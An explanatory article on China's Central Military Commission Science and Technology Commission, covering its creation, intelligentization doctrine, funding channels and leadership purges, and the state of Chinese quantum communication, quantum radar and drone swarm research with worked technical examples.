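# Quantum technology, brain science and drone swarms in the programme of China's Central Military Commission Science and Technology Commission

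## How the commission was set up, what it does and how its priorities are known

The Science and Technology Commission steers long-range research for China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It reports to the Central Military Commission (CMC), the body under Xi Jinping that commands those forces. The Science and Technology Commission advises the high command on future weapons, funds some research and tries to draw civilian scientists and companies into military work. Its best-known priority is artificial intelligence (AI). Its leaders and other military writers have also linked AI to quantum technology, drone swarms, brain science and the study of how to influence an opponent's perception and judgement.

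Most of what foreigners know about the commission comes from plans, speeches and articles that Chinese institutions have published in Chinese. The main English-language guide to this material is the work of Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese military technology. Other military departments, civilian ministries and provinces also fund the fields that the commission supports, so it is easy to credit the commission with work that they pay for.

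### The reform of 2015–2016

Before the reform, the General Armament Department managed the PLA's weapons, and the science committee was part of it. In *Keeping Up with the Jundui*, Tai Ming Cheung (2019) traces the reform to a leading group on military reform that the CMC formed in March 2014 with Xi at its head. The group held more than 800 forums and seminars and approved a plan in July 2015. The CMC released the plan that November and began carrying it out at the end of the year.

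The reformers broke up the General Armament Department. Management of the weapons programme went to a new Equipment Development Department. Responsibility for the ground forces' own equipment, which had biased the old department towards the army, moved to a new army headquarters. The science committee rose to the rank of a commission reporting directly to the CMC, one of fifteen organs at that level. (English names for it vary. Cheung writes "Committee" and shortens it to CSTC; other writers prefer "Commission" and CMC S&TC.)

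Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who had run the old committee, stayed on as director of the new commission. Liu is a research scientist with a doctorate in physics from Tsinghua University, and he worked on particle accelerators and high-power microwaves.

Cheung sees the promotion as a sign that Xi was serious about original research and wanted a high-level body to coordinate it, though he calls his first thoughts on the reform speculative. His reading fits the wider policy of those years. China's arms industry had grown by absorbing foreign designs, and Xi had concluded that foreign countries would no longer sell the most important technologies. In November 2015 he called for "asymmetric" measures in fields where China was otherwise unlikely to catch up by 2050. A commission that did not handle day-to-day procurement was presumably better placed to look for such measures than a committee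 inside the purchasing department.

### Intelligentization and the argument for overtaking

The commission's interest in AI reflects a theory of how warfare develops. PLA writers call the present stage "informatization", meaning forces that depend on networks, sensors and data. They expect the next stage to be "intelligentization", in which AI and related technologies shape how forces fight. Kania (2018), in *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation*, lists the uses Chinese researchers were then pursuing: unmanned systems, the fusion and analysis of intelligence, war games and training, information warfare, and support for commanders' decisions. The CMC's Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, had called for AI in planning and command.

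The idea gained much of its urgency in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Within weeks the journal *China Military Science* published the proceedings of a workshop on what the match meant for military command, with participants from the PLA's leading academies. Kania suggests that the match was China's "Sputnik moment" and helped bring about the national AI plan of July 2017.

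In 2017, as a delegate to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, Liu argued that AI would change how the military organises, equips and fights, and lead to a profound military revolution. He said China must use the chance offered by disruptive technology to overtake on the bend (弯道超车), a driving metaphor for passing the leader where the road turns. He warned, "if you don't disrupt, you will be disrupted!"

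The argument is roughly that the United States built its lead in an earlier kind of warfare through decades of investment in satellites, networks and precision weapons. A latecomer that makes the same investments stays behind, because the leader keeps advancing. When the basis of military power changes, however, part of the leader's investment loses its value and both sides start again closer together. Kania makes a similar point herself, describing the competition in AI and quantum technology as far more level than the one in information-centred warfare.

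The same reasoning applies to any young field in which the United States has no long lead, so quantum technology or brain science can take AI's place in it with little change. Liu has also spoken about biotechnology and hybrid intelligence, which combines human and machine intelligence in one system. But the argument has an obvious gap, because a new technology gives every country a chance to get ahead, including the one already leading, and AlphaGo was the work of an American-owned company. Liu concedes this in the second half of his slogan. He also had an interest in the conclusion, because he headed the body that would pick the disruptive projects.

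The idea has outlasted his tenure. The American research organisation RAND (2026) analysed statements by senior officers and more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA ties. Its researchers describe intelligentization as a top priority of Xi's, meant to help the PLA match or surpass the US military by mid-century.

### From an idea to a project

The commission has built up several channels to turn such priorities into research. Expert groups of scientists advise it on particular fields, including unmanned systems. A plan and a fund for frontier technology support work on themes the commission chooses. From 2018 it added channels for researchers to propose their own ideas.

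Marcus Clay, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, described these in a 2020 article for The Diplomat, *The PLA's New Push for Military Technology Innovation*. The largest is the National Defense Science and Technology Special Innovation Zone. Despite its name, it seems to be a funding programme, not a place, and the commission's innovation bureau sponsors it. A rapid response group manages it, with staff partly from the CMC and partly from the government of Shenzhen, the southern city at the centre of China's electronics industry.

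In April 2020 the programme asked for proposals under the name "Spark Topics" (火花课题). Proposals had to be innovative and have disruptive potential, and applicants had to meet basic standards of research integrity. The call defined disruptive potential broadly, so a proposal could qualify if it would seize the scientific high ground, had key military applications or promised a revolutionary change in forms of combat. The commission also opened an office in Haidian, Beijing's university district, to receive such proposals routinely.

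The first "open house day" followed on 12 September 2020. Beforehand, the commission had checked and accepted 755 ideas that members of the public had sent in online or by post. On the day, 44 representatives of universities, research institutes and technology companies met the commission's leaders in Beijing. The organisers gave preference to younger researchers and to firms outside the traditional arms industry, and planned to repeat the event every month.

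In the summer of 2020, an engineer at a small robotics company, for example, could submit an idea through the commission's website. The commission accepted 755 ideas after a first check, which seems to mean that it admitted them for consideration, since Clay mentions no money. It then invited 44 people to Beijing to present their ideas to its leaders. Official reports do not explain how it chose them or how many ideas each of them brought, so nobody can work out a success rate. The leaders directed the commission's offices to take "follow-up actions", but the public record does not show what the offices did next, whether they paid any of the presenters or whether any unit tried the inventions. Clay compares the event with the US Air Force's "Pitch Day", at which officers sign contracts on the spot, and notes that the Chinese version had no signings.

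At about the same time, the Equipment Development Department opened a "Rapid Support" page on its procurement website, where companies could propose projects for quick assistance or for the quick conversion of civilian technology to military use. Clay could not establish whether the page was directly linked to the commission's programme, but took the timing as a sign of some coordination. The two offices could equally have been responding to the same pressure from above. A small company with a "rapid" military research grant may have received it from either body.

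### The comparison with DARPA

Foreign writers often compare the commission to DARPA, the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It hires programme managers for a few years at a time and gives them budgets to pay universities and companies for research that may well fail.

Kania writes that the commission "seeks to act as" a "DARPA with Chinese characteristics" to catalyse disruption. She puts the phrase in quotation marks but gives no source, so it is unclear whether the commission's own people use the comparison. Clay judges that the commission lacks both DARPA's name recognition and its "vision and research prowess". Clay is assessing what the commission has achieved, whereas Kania is describing its ambition, so they disagree less than they seem to. Clay gives no measure for this judgement, though, and made it only two years after the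 innovation zone began.

The comparison with DARPA fits the commission's purpose quite well, but it is weak evidence of how the commission works and no evidence that it works well. The Spark Topics call asked for the kind of high-risk work that DARPA exists to fund, and the commission looked for people whom the established arms companies would not have brought to it. However, the commission stands directly under the supreme command and advises it on weapons development as a whole, which is a wider and more political job than DARPA's. This fits Cheung's description of the commission as a coordinating mechanism. DARPA's admirers usually credit its record to independent managers who can start and end programmes, but neither Kania's nor Clay's account of the commission mentions such managers. Neither account gives a budget for the commission or names a weapon that came out of its programmes.

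### Who pays, and how outsiders can tell

A Chinese laboratory that works on a technology with military uses may receive funding from the commission, another part of the PLA or a civilian programme, so its work alone is not evidence of the commission's priorities.

The commission's own programme is the narrowest category. It includes the Special Innovation Zone and its Spark Topics, and a project counts only if a source names the commission as its sponsor.

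Other PLA bodies also run programmes. The Equipment Development Department has a fund for key defence laboratories, which according to Kania has paid for several projects on quantum radar and sensing. The Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research institute, has its own centres for AI and frontier technologies. Such work is evidence that the military wants a technology, but not that the commission chose it.

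There are also national civilian programmes, which are usually the largest and most visible. Cheung lists quantum communication and neuroscience among the subjects of a set of national megaprojects meant to produce breakthroughs by 2030. The Ministry of Science and Technology called for proposals in 2016 to support that effort. A physicist or neuroscientist with such a grant may never have dealt with the military.

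Published budgets do little to clarify this. Cheung notes that much of the state's money for defence research passes through a civilian agency, the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, and does not appear in the official defence budget. State-owned arms companies also sign agreements with universities, and the announcements often leave out who is paying.

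The Chinese state also deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military research. Under its policy of military-civil fusion (军民融合), the armed forces draw on civilian research and companies, and civilian industry draws on military work. The policy suits these technologies because private firms were driving China's progress in AI and universities its progress in quantum science. Xi heads the Party committee in charge of it. How well the policy works is less certain. Kania describes a long history of mixed success, and Clay reports the view that the new campaigns to recruit civilians are themselves a sign that fusion had gone less smoothly than the Party wished. More recently, *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung 2025) describes "national strategic integration" as a bigger and broader successor that joins the most strategic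 parts of the economy, the research system and the armed forces. A civilian grant does not become a military one because a fusion policy exists, though the policy does make later military use of the research more likely.

The abbreviation CSTC is also ambiguous. In Cheung's 2019 chapter it stands for the military commission, but in his 2025 report it stands for the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Communist Party created in 2023 to direct science across the whole country. A search for the abbreviation will return material on both.

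Kania reads what Chinese institutions publish for Chinese readers. Her 2018 brief cites government plans, a ministry's guide for grant applicants, the defence ministry's website, a PLA journal, the state news agency and the trade press. Few English-language reporters do this slow work, which reveals priorities that the PLA has never announced in English. Readers can check much of it, since a grant guide, for example, is a public document with a date and an issuing office.

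Open sources also have limits. Secret programmes leave no trace in them, or a misleading one. Some notes in Kania's studies offer details only "upon request", so readers have to take the claims on trust, and one note in the 2018 brief links to a copy in Google's cache instead of the news report itself. The sources also differ in weight. When the Joint Staff Department calls for AI in command systems, it commits itself as an institution. An officer who writes in a military journal is usually arguing for something that the PLA has not yet adopted, and such articles are not doctrine. A shipyard's chief designer who promises a revolution in submarines has a commercial interest in the claim. RAND's larger sample of journal articles reduces the risk of relying on one eccentric author, but even a hundred articles show only what PLA scholars discuss, not what the commission funds.

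### The commission since Liu Guozhi

Liu was succeeded by Zhao Xiaozhe, a vice admiral and specialist in information systems for command and control. Zhao was born in 1963, took his degrees in Dalian and entered the Chinese Academy of Engineering in 2011. He also sat on the Communist Party's Central Committee, as Liu had.

China's national academies no longer list either man as a member. On 18 August 2026, the Chinese business news group Caixin reported in *中国工程院撤下军委科技委原主任、海军中将赵晓哲院士简历* (2026) that the Academy of Engineering had taken Zhao's name and biography off its website, and that Liu's name had gone from the list of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The English version, *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026), noted that this had happened "without an official announcement".

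Five months earlier, Caixin's *Three Top Defense Scientists Removed From China's Elite Engineering Academy* (2026) had recorded the same quiet deletion of Wu Manqing, Zhao Xiangeng and Wei Yiyin, all former executives of state arms conglomerates. During a purge, such a deletion suggests that the person is in serious trouble. For Liu and Zhao, this remains an inference, because no official statement of charges against either man has come to light.

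The purge around them is beyond doubt. On 28 August 2026 the standing committee of the National People's Congress removed General Zhang Youxia as a vice chairman of the CMC and General Liu Zhenli as a member. The state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, published the official text that evening as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会决定免职的名单* (2026). It contains only those two decisions and gives no reasons. The legislature also dropped both generals and ten other members from its list of deputies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China removes Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli from military*.

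In February, *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022. It listed another 65 as missing or possibly purged, mostly because they were absent from meetings they should have attended. Seventeen of the 101 came from the organs directly under the CMC. The study's discussion of that group accounts for eleven people in four organs, none of which is the science commission.

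The purge has been more open on the procurement side of the 2016 reform. Zhang Youxia and then Li Shangfu headed the Equipment Development Department, which buys the PLA's weapons, and the state has publicly removed both. Li, who had gone on to become defence minister, was removed in 2023. By contrast, the first two directors of the commission that plans the PLA's research have vanished from the academies without explanation. Corruption in weapons procurement is one known cause of the wider purge, especially in the missile force. Lin and colleagues think that politics also played a large part, and no public information connects the research commission's grants with either cause.

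It is unclear who directs the commission now. Caixin calls Zhao its former director but names no successor, and no announcement of one has surfaced. The CMC has begun to fill other vacancies. Associated Press' *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) reported in July that Xi had promoted two officers to general, including the new head of the military's anti-corruption body, possibly ahead of a larger reorganisation.

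Outsiders can't easily judge whether any of this has changed the research programme. Lin and colleagues found that acting commanders had kept routine operations going, while some large exercises were late or less complex, but they did not study research. Projects in university laboratories could well continue while the director is absent, at least until their grants run out, and a new director might want new themes. The journal articles in RAND's sample run to July 2025, more than two years into the current round of purges, and still treat intelligentization as the goal.

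## Quantum technology: secure links, sensing and computing since 2013

Quantum technologies use the behaviour of single particles, such as atoms or photons, to send, measure or process information. Chinese physicists had worked on them for years before the leadership took a close interest. In 2008 the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up an experimental network for quantum encryption in the eastern city of Hefei. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), began to reveal how extensively American intelligence had penetrated foreign networks, including China's.

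Kania treats the leaks as the moment when quantum science became a security priority. That autumn Xi Jinping and other members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, met Pan Jianwei, the physicist who leads the work at USTC, and watched a demonstration of quantum communication. Official media later described Snowden and Pan as the two main figures in the "drama" of China's quantum programme. Kania writes that Chinese scientists have apparently had almost unlimited resources since then.

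The leaks appear to have enlarged a programme that was already under way. *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (Federici, 2025), a study for a body that advises the US Congress, traces China's first quantum satellite to a space-science programme of 2011. Chinese firms' patent applications on quantum encryption doubled between 2012 and 2013, but the numbers were small, rising from under 20 to nearly 40, and the leaks came halfway through 2013.

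The Chinese Academy of Sciences launched that satellite, Micius, in August 2016. The following year Pan's team used it to send pairs of linked photons to ground stations 1,200 kilometres apart, farther than any optical fibre could carry them. On 29 September 2017 the team opened a 2,000-kilometre fibre link between Beijing and Shanghai with a video call to Vienna, encrypted using both the link and the satellite. *Decade of Policy Support Drives Quantum Breakthroughs* (2026), by Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, lists the link's main funders as the state planning commission, the science ministry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all civilian bodies.

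Also in 2017, the government began building a national laboratory for quantum information in Hefei, with initial funding of 7 billion yuan (about $1.06 billion). Pan said that some of its research would be "of immediate use" to the armed forces. Two years earlier, he had told an interviewer that China could already make full use of quantum communication in a local war.

### How quantum key distribution works

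These projects use quantum key distribution, which gives two people a shared random key. They encrypt a message with the key and send it over an ordinary line.

In the standard version, the sender encodes each bit of the key in the polarisation of a single photon, the direction in which its light wave vibrates. For each photon she randomly picks one of two settings, either vertical and horizontal or the two diagonals. The receiver does not know her choice, so he also picks a setting at random. He reads the bit correctly if his setting matches hers, but otherwise his result is random. Afterwards they tell each other over an open channel which settings they used, without revealing the bits, and discard the photons for which the settings differed, about half of the total.

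An eavesdropper has to measure each photon to learn anything, and must then send a replacement. She does not know the setting either, so she guesses wrongly half the time. Her replacement then has the wrong polarisation, and the receiver gets the wrong bit in half of those cases. An eavesdropper who intercepts every photon therefore causes errors in about 25% of the bits that the two parties keep.

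To detect an eavesdropper, the sender and receiver publicly compare some bits of the key and then discard them. If the eavesdropper intercepted the whole transmission, the chance that 20 compared bits all agree is 0.75 to the 20th power, or about 0.3%. With 100 bits, it is less than one in a trillion.

Real fibres and detectors also cause errors. An eavesdropper who intercepts only one photon in ten adds 2.5 percentage points to the error rate, which could be mistaken for noise. The two parties therefore assume that an eavesdropper caused every error, calculate the most she could have learned, and shorten the key mathematically until her knowledge of it is negligible. If the error rate is too high, they discard the key.

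### Why the network falls short of "absolute security"

The security proofs for quantum key distribution cover only the photons in transit and assume that the devices at both ends work as intended. Researchers have broken into commercial systems by shining bright light at the detectors. The two parties also need a separate way to verify each other's identity. An enemy who cannot read the key can still disturb the line until the parties have to discard every key, which would matter a good deal in a war.

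Distance is the larger problem. Even in good fibre, only about one photon in a hundred survives 100 kilometres, and practically none survive 1,000. An amplifier cannot help, because copying an unknown quantum state disturbs it just as an eavesdropper would. The engineers of the Beijing–Shanghai link therefore divided it with 32 "trusted nodes". The equipment at each node turns the key back into ordinary data and encrypts it again for the next stretch, so a spy with access to one node could read the key without intercepting any photons.

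Chinese officials have promised "absolute security" from the technology, but Kania suspects this may prove an illusion. In *Quantum Hegemony?* (2018), a study for the Center for a New American Security, she and John Costello expected the networks to be "unhackable" in theory but probably still open to exploitation. The NSA advises against quantum key distribution for national security systems and prefers post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers to solve.

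China has still kept expanding the network. According to Federici, by August 2025 it had more than 10,000 kilometres of fibre and 145 backbone nodes, and it reached 80 cities. He thinks Beijing probably wants a global system for government, military and financial users. But the users he describes are government offices, banks and industrial companies, and he identifies no PLA units.

Researchers are also working on the technology's weak points. In early 2026 Pan's team reported distributing keys over about 100 kilometres of fibre with a method that stays secure even if someone has tampered with the devices. In February another group described a network built from photonic chips, with 20 users and a total span of 3,700 kilometres, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Researchers Build Quantum Key Distribution Chip Network Covering 3,700 km* (2026). The German research institute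 MERICS expects a quantum satellite in a much higher orbit around 2027.

A network that distributes entanglement, and so could do without trusted nodes, is much further off. Entangled particles are linked so that measurements on them agree more closely than ordinary physics allows. A draft call for proposals from China's national quantum megaproject, *“量子通信与量子计算机”国家科技重大专项2024年度项目申报指南*, set targets for one approach. Projects lasting about five years were to build a city network with at least six nodes and transfer quantum states over at least 20 kilometres of fibre.

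### Quantum radar and the limits of its range

Quantum sensing uses the sensitivity of quantum states to measure time, motion, gravity, magnetic fields or faint light. The boldest Chinese claim came in September 2016, when an institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group announced a single-photon quantum radar, built with Pan's group at USTC, that could detect targets 100 kilometres away. The military newspaper *PLA Daily* called quantum radar the "nemesis" of stealth aircraft. In *Disruption Under the Radar*, Kania and Armitage (2017) thought that a working version could cancel out billions of dollars of American spending on stealth, but noted that the research was still at the prototype stage.

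A quantum radar of this kind produces entangled pairs of photons, sends one photon of each pair towards the target and keeps the other. When light comes back, the operator compares it with the stored photons. A true echo keeps a trace of the original correlation, which makes it easier to distinguish from uncorrelated noise from the sky.

Physicists have calculated that this can improve sensitivity at most fourfold, or by 6 decibels, over an ordinary radar that transmits the same energy. But a radar signal spreads out on the way to the target and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of distance. Range therefore grows only with the fourth root of sensitivity, and a fourfold gain extends it by a factor of about 1.4.

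If an ordinary radar can detect a conventional fighter at 400 kilometres, a stealth design that cuts the aircraft's echo to a thousandth would reduce that range to about 71 kilometres. A perfect quantum radar would raise it to about 100 kilometres, which is useful but leaves most of the benefit of stealth intact. Quadrupling the ordinary radar's transmitted power would give the same improvement.

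Even that gain is hard to reach, because the radar must store the twin photons until the echo returns. For a target 100 kilometres away, this takes two thirds of a millisecond. Storing light for that long would take a coil of good fibre more than 130 kilometres long, and only about two photons in a thousand would come out, which is too few to keep the advantage.

The 2016 announcement does not contradict these limits. The claimed range was reportedly five times that of an earlier laboratory prototype, so the figure compares two experimental devices rather than a quantum radar with a conventional one. Kania and Armitage do not give the target's size or the transmitted power. A laser with very sensitive detectors can also pick up objects at 100 kilometres without entanglement.

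Similar claims still appear. The Star's *China mass producing next-gen quantum radar detector to track aircraft like F-22* (2025) reported that a Chinese centre could mass-produce a new single-photon detector. Better detectors would help any system that works with faint light, and the uses named in the article include quantum networks, laser ranging and imaging. But a detector is only one component and does not by itself overcome the limit on range. Federici judges that Chinese quantum sensing as a whole remains mostly in the laboratory and "operationally unproven".

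### Submarines and code-breaking

Navigation is a more plausible military use. A submerged submarine cannot receive satellite signals, so it works out its position from its own measurements of acceleration and rotation, and small errors add up over time. Instruments that use atoms to make these measurements could slow the build-up of errors. In November 2017 the China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation and USTC agreed to set up three joint laboratories, for quantum navigation, communication and detection.

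The military is following foreign progress closely. In July 2025 a navigation laboratory at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology published a bulletin, *外军量子导航动态简报*, on an American contract with Honeywell and an Australian trial aboard a navy training ship. The bulletin is not evidence of a Chinese instrument at sea. Federici quotes Pan as saying that China "started late in quantum sensing", but in a review completed in December 2023, *量子信息科技的发展现状与展望*, Pan put China at a leading or advanced level in several branches of precision measurement.

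Quantum computers threaten encryption because a large one could run Shor's algorithm, which finds the prime factors of very large numbers. Much internet encryption is secure only because nobody can do that quickly. A Chinese review from 2026, *Information security*, puts the requirement at about a million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, far more than present machines have. China Telecom's Tianyan-504 has 504, and USTC's Zuchongzhi-3, which became available to remote users in October 2025, has 105, though the errors that qubits make matter as much as their number.

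Reports of a quantum computer's speed are a poor guide to the threat it poses to encryption. Xinhua's *China speeds up quantum tech transfer, building supply chains from lab research* (2025) described a new machine in Hefei as 450 million times faster than the leading supercomputer, but only at one particular problem. China could have a more advanced machine in secret. The body that published Federici's study presumes that China is hiding its most advanced work, but it makes this assumption for a policy recommendation. The threat exists even before a machine can break encryption, because a spy can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. China plans to have national standards for post-quantum cryptography within three years, according to Quantum Computing Report, so its planners evidently do not expect quantum links to protect everything.

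### What joins quantum technology to AI

Kania links the two fields mainly through strategy, as areas where China hopes to overtake the United States. Her 2018 brief covers them in separate chapters and describes no weapon or command system that combines them.

Some PLA researchers want to combine quantum computing with AI. In *Quantum intelligent games* (2024), Liu Jun of the Academy of Military Sciences proposed joining both with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does. Liu argues that this would improve on ordinary AI in computing power, algorithms, data and the structure of the game, and foresees uses from national strategy down to tactics. He reviews his team's experiments, but presents the framework as a first attempt and its military uses as future possibilities.

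AI already helps quantum machines work. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *量子人工智能*, review AI programs that calibrate quantum devices, read out their results and correct their errors. In March 2026, the Beijing company QBoson showed a computer that uses AI to monitor and adjust itself. Yang and colleagues also describe the use of quantum computing for AI, including quantum versions of neural networks that are difficult to train. One obstacle is the "barren plateau", where changing a quantum circuit's settings makes almost no measurable difference to the result as the circuit grows, so the training program cannot determine which changes would improve it.

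In January 2026, the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* reported a military claim that the PLA was developing more than ten quantum cyber tools and had tried several in "front-line missions", according to HSToday's *China Claims Over 10 Quantum-Based Cyber Weapons Are Being Tested for Warfare*. A supercomputing laboratory at the National University of Defense Technology leads the work, which is meant to extract intelligence from public cyberspace. C4 Defence's *The Chinese People’s Liberation Army Enhances Its Quantum Warfare Capabilities* (2026) adds that the projects involve AI.

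The accounts differ on important points. Sunny Cheung credits the announcement to the Information Support Force, the PLA branch responsible for networks, and quotes the Chinese phrase as "more than ten types of experimental equipment" (十余型试验装备). This is much vaguer than the "weapons" in English headlines. No account names a device, describes a mission or gives a test result. It is also unclear whether any of the tools contains a quantum processor. A supercomputing laboratory could be simulating quantum algorithms on ordinary hardware, which would be real research but give no quantum speed-up. No public evidence yet shows a working military system in which quantum hardware improves AI.

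### Who pays for the research

Most of the publicly visible funding is civilian. Anhui, the province around Hefei, announced a quantum fund of 10 billion yuan in 2017. Sunny Cheung counts at least 12 provinces with their own quantum plans and puts total investment in Chinese quantum companies at 11.2 billion yuan by mid-March 2026.

The newest large programme is civilian too. In autumn 2026 Hefei National Laboratory invited proposals for quantum materials, devices and equipment under the National Key Research and Development Program. According to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Solicits Bids for Major Quantum Hardware Initiative to Accelerate Tech Autonomy* (2026), a team may have up to six member organisations and must include a company that makes and sells advanced scientific instruments, unless a company leads the team. The laboratory's own researchers may not apply. Applications closed on 5 November,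 so there are no results yet. The call addresses China's dependence on imported cooling, optical and control components, a weakness Federici had pointed out. ChinaTechNews calls such hardware vital to military modernisation, which may be true, but the rules it describes give the PLA no part in choosing the projects.

The known military grants are much smaller, although larger ones may be secret. Kania and Armitage found that the Equipment Development Department, besides its grants to key laboratories, was funding four quantum radar projects at 500,000 yuan each, about $300,000 in all. In 2018 the Academy of Military Sciences brought in 120 researchers from across the armed forces, whose main specialities included AI-assisted unmanned vehicles and quantum technology, according to South China Morning Post's *China enlists top scientists in mission to become military tech superpower*.

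No known published grant names the Science and Technology Commission as the sponsor of quantum research. The closest evidence is a guide to research funding that Nanchang Hangkong University posted in 2022, *各类科技项目信息指南*. It describes the technology fund of the "173 Plan", a defence research programme with a rapid response group that the commission set up. The fund mainly supports researchers under 45, with 2 to 3 million yuan for a major project and up to 1 million for an ordinary one. Its main fields include military AI, target detection and advanced computing, but the guide does not mention quantum technology. Quantum projects could still fall under one of these fields, but outsiders can't easily check because the public part of the fund's call included only 19 of its 403 research topics.

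## Drone swarms: from the 67-aircraft test of 2016 to vehicle-launched systems

A swarm is a group of unmanned vehicles that coordinate by exchanging information, without a person steering each one. Outsiders can follow China's work on swarms more easily than its military quantum research, because the main developer, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), has shown its aircraft on film since 2016. CETC also announced its quantum radar that year.

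### The tests of 2016 and 2017

At the Zhuhai air show in November 2016, CETC released a video of 67 small fixed-wing drones flying in formation. It had worked on the drones with Tsinghua University and the company Posong Technology. Kania describes the test in *Swarms at War*, her July 2017 article in the journal China Brief. The drones reportedly communicated over a network with no central node, so the loss of any one aircraft would not cut off the rest. Chinese media also showed a computer-generated sequence of a swarm finding and destroying a missile launcher.

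In June 2017 CETC announced a flight of 119 drones. They took off from catapults and flew in formations, according to China Daily's *China launches record-breaking drone swarm* (2017). *Drone swarms vs conventional arms* (Feng 2017), in the Financial Times, describes the aircraft as little larger than model planes and the catapults as, in effect, huge rubber bands. CETC flew 200 drones later that year.

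These tests showed that CETC could launch a large number of aircraft and keep them in formation. This is harder with fixed-wing drones than with quadcopters, which can hover while waiting for the others. The published accounts mention no search for a real target, no jamming and no losses that the swarm had to make up for.

CETC presented its flights of 67 and 119 drones as world records. The 67 drones beat a US Navy record of 50, according to Mönch's *Swarm Intelligence Key to Future Development*. But *China launches record-breaking UAV swarm* (2017), on the blog UAV Actual, pointed out that three American fighters had already released 103 Perdix micro-drones in October 2016. The Pentagon did not publicise that flight until January 2017, which may explain CETC's claim. The flight of 119 drones beat both American figures. Kania thinks the Chinese tests deliberately used more drones than the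 American tests they followed.

The number of drones is a poor measure of a swarm's capability, though. In early 2017 a private company flew 1,000 drones over Guangzhou, and Chinese military experts said that small drones of this kind could carry separate parts of a larger military system. Kania found both the sophistication of the display and its link to the military unclear. In a later show over the same city by the drone maker EHang, each drone flew to a programmed position and landed if it could not get there, according to an article posted by the China Aerospace Studies Institute. Drones programmed this way can form a picture of a ship without communicating with one another about what to do next.

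If CETC's network worked as described, its 67 drones were therefore a greater technical achievement than the 1,000. However, film of a formation can't show whether the drones coordinated in flight, because scripted drones can look exactly the same. A better test would be to remove several aircraft or change the task halfway through and see how the drones respond. Three years later, in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), Kania still found it difficult to judge the sophistication of the weapons that China advertised as "autonomous".

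### How a swarm agrees without a leader

Drones without a leader need a way to settle on a common direction. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey of drone research, lists "consensus algorithms" among the usual methods. The textbook version is an averaging rule. Each drone compares its heading with those of its neighbours, meaning the drones it can communicate with, and turns by a fixed fraction of the differences:

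new heading = old heading + fraction × (sum of the differences from its neighbours)

Suppose three drones are in a line with headings of 0, 30 and 90 degrees, and the fraction is 0.25. The middle drone can communicate with the outer two, but the outer two can't communicate with each other.

- The first drone is 30 degrees below its only neighbour, so it turns by 0.25 × 30 and moves to 7.5.
- The middle drone has differences of −30 and +60, which add up to 30, so it moves from 30 to 37.5.
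- The third drone is 60 degrees above its neighbour, so it moves from 90 to 75.

The second round gives headings of 15, about 39.4 and about 65.6 degrees. The gap between the two outer headings shrinks by a quarter each round, and after ten rounds the headings are roughly 37.5, 40 and 42.5 degrees. If the drones continue, all three reach 40 degrees.

The result is 40 because that is the average of the starting headings. Whenever a drone turns towards a neighbour, the neighbour turns towards it by the same amount, so the total of the headings stays at 120. No drone needs data on the total or the number of drones.

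The fraction has to be small. With a fraction of 1, the same drones would move to 30, 60 and 30, then to 60, 0 and 60, and then to 0, 120 and 0, swinging further from agreement each time. (A real system must also allow for the fact that 350 degrees and 10 degrees are close together, which plain averaging of the numbers misses.)

### What AI adds, and why communications matter

The averaging rule is ordinary arithmetic with no machine learning, so a swarm can fly in formation without much AI. AI is more useful for recognising objects in camera images, dividing up tasks and replanning when something changes.

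Suppose five drones have to survey a flooded district. Each can estimate how long it would need to cover each part of the district and send its estimates to the others. Each part then goes to the drone best placed to cover it. If one drone fails, the other four repeat the exchange and divide up its area. Machine learning can improve the estimates or help the drones choose a plan when there are too many combinations to check.

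Xiang Xiaojia of the National University of Defense Technology told state television that each drone in the swarm carries "an intelligent algorithm" and that the drones cooperate through "autonomous negotiation", according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). The swarm had trained in simulators and in real flights.

All of this depends on the drones receiving each other's messages. In the example above, suppose the link between the middle drone and the third one fails at the start. The first two drones then settle on 15 degrees while the third stays at 90, and the swarm has split though no aircraft is damaged. A faulty drone that keeps transmitting but no longer turns is worse, because the others gradually adopt its heading. When drones divide tasks, out-of-date messages can send two of them to the same place and none to another.

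A Chinese review, *Interference management for UAV swarms* (2025), describes how radio interference, conflicting sensor data and changes in weather or terrain can combine to weaken a swarm. More computing on board makes the drones less dependent on their communication links. But a human supervisor needs a link to stop or redirect them, so people may be unable to recall a swarm that can keep operating without communications.

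### Why PLA writers value swarms

PLA writers mainly expect swarms to overwhelm defences. A ship or an air-defence unit can deal with only so many targets at once, so if enough drones arrive together, some should get through. Kania found Chinese discussions of such "saturation assaults" against high-value targets, perhaps including American aircraft carriers.

Small drones are also cheap compared with the missiles used to shoot them down. Because a swarm spreads its sensors and other equipment over many aircraft, it can lose some and continue. CETC engineer Zhao Yanjie made these points in 2017 and called intelligent swarms a disruptive force that would "change rules of the game".

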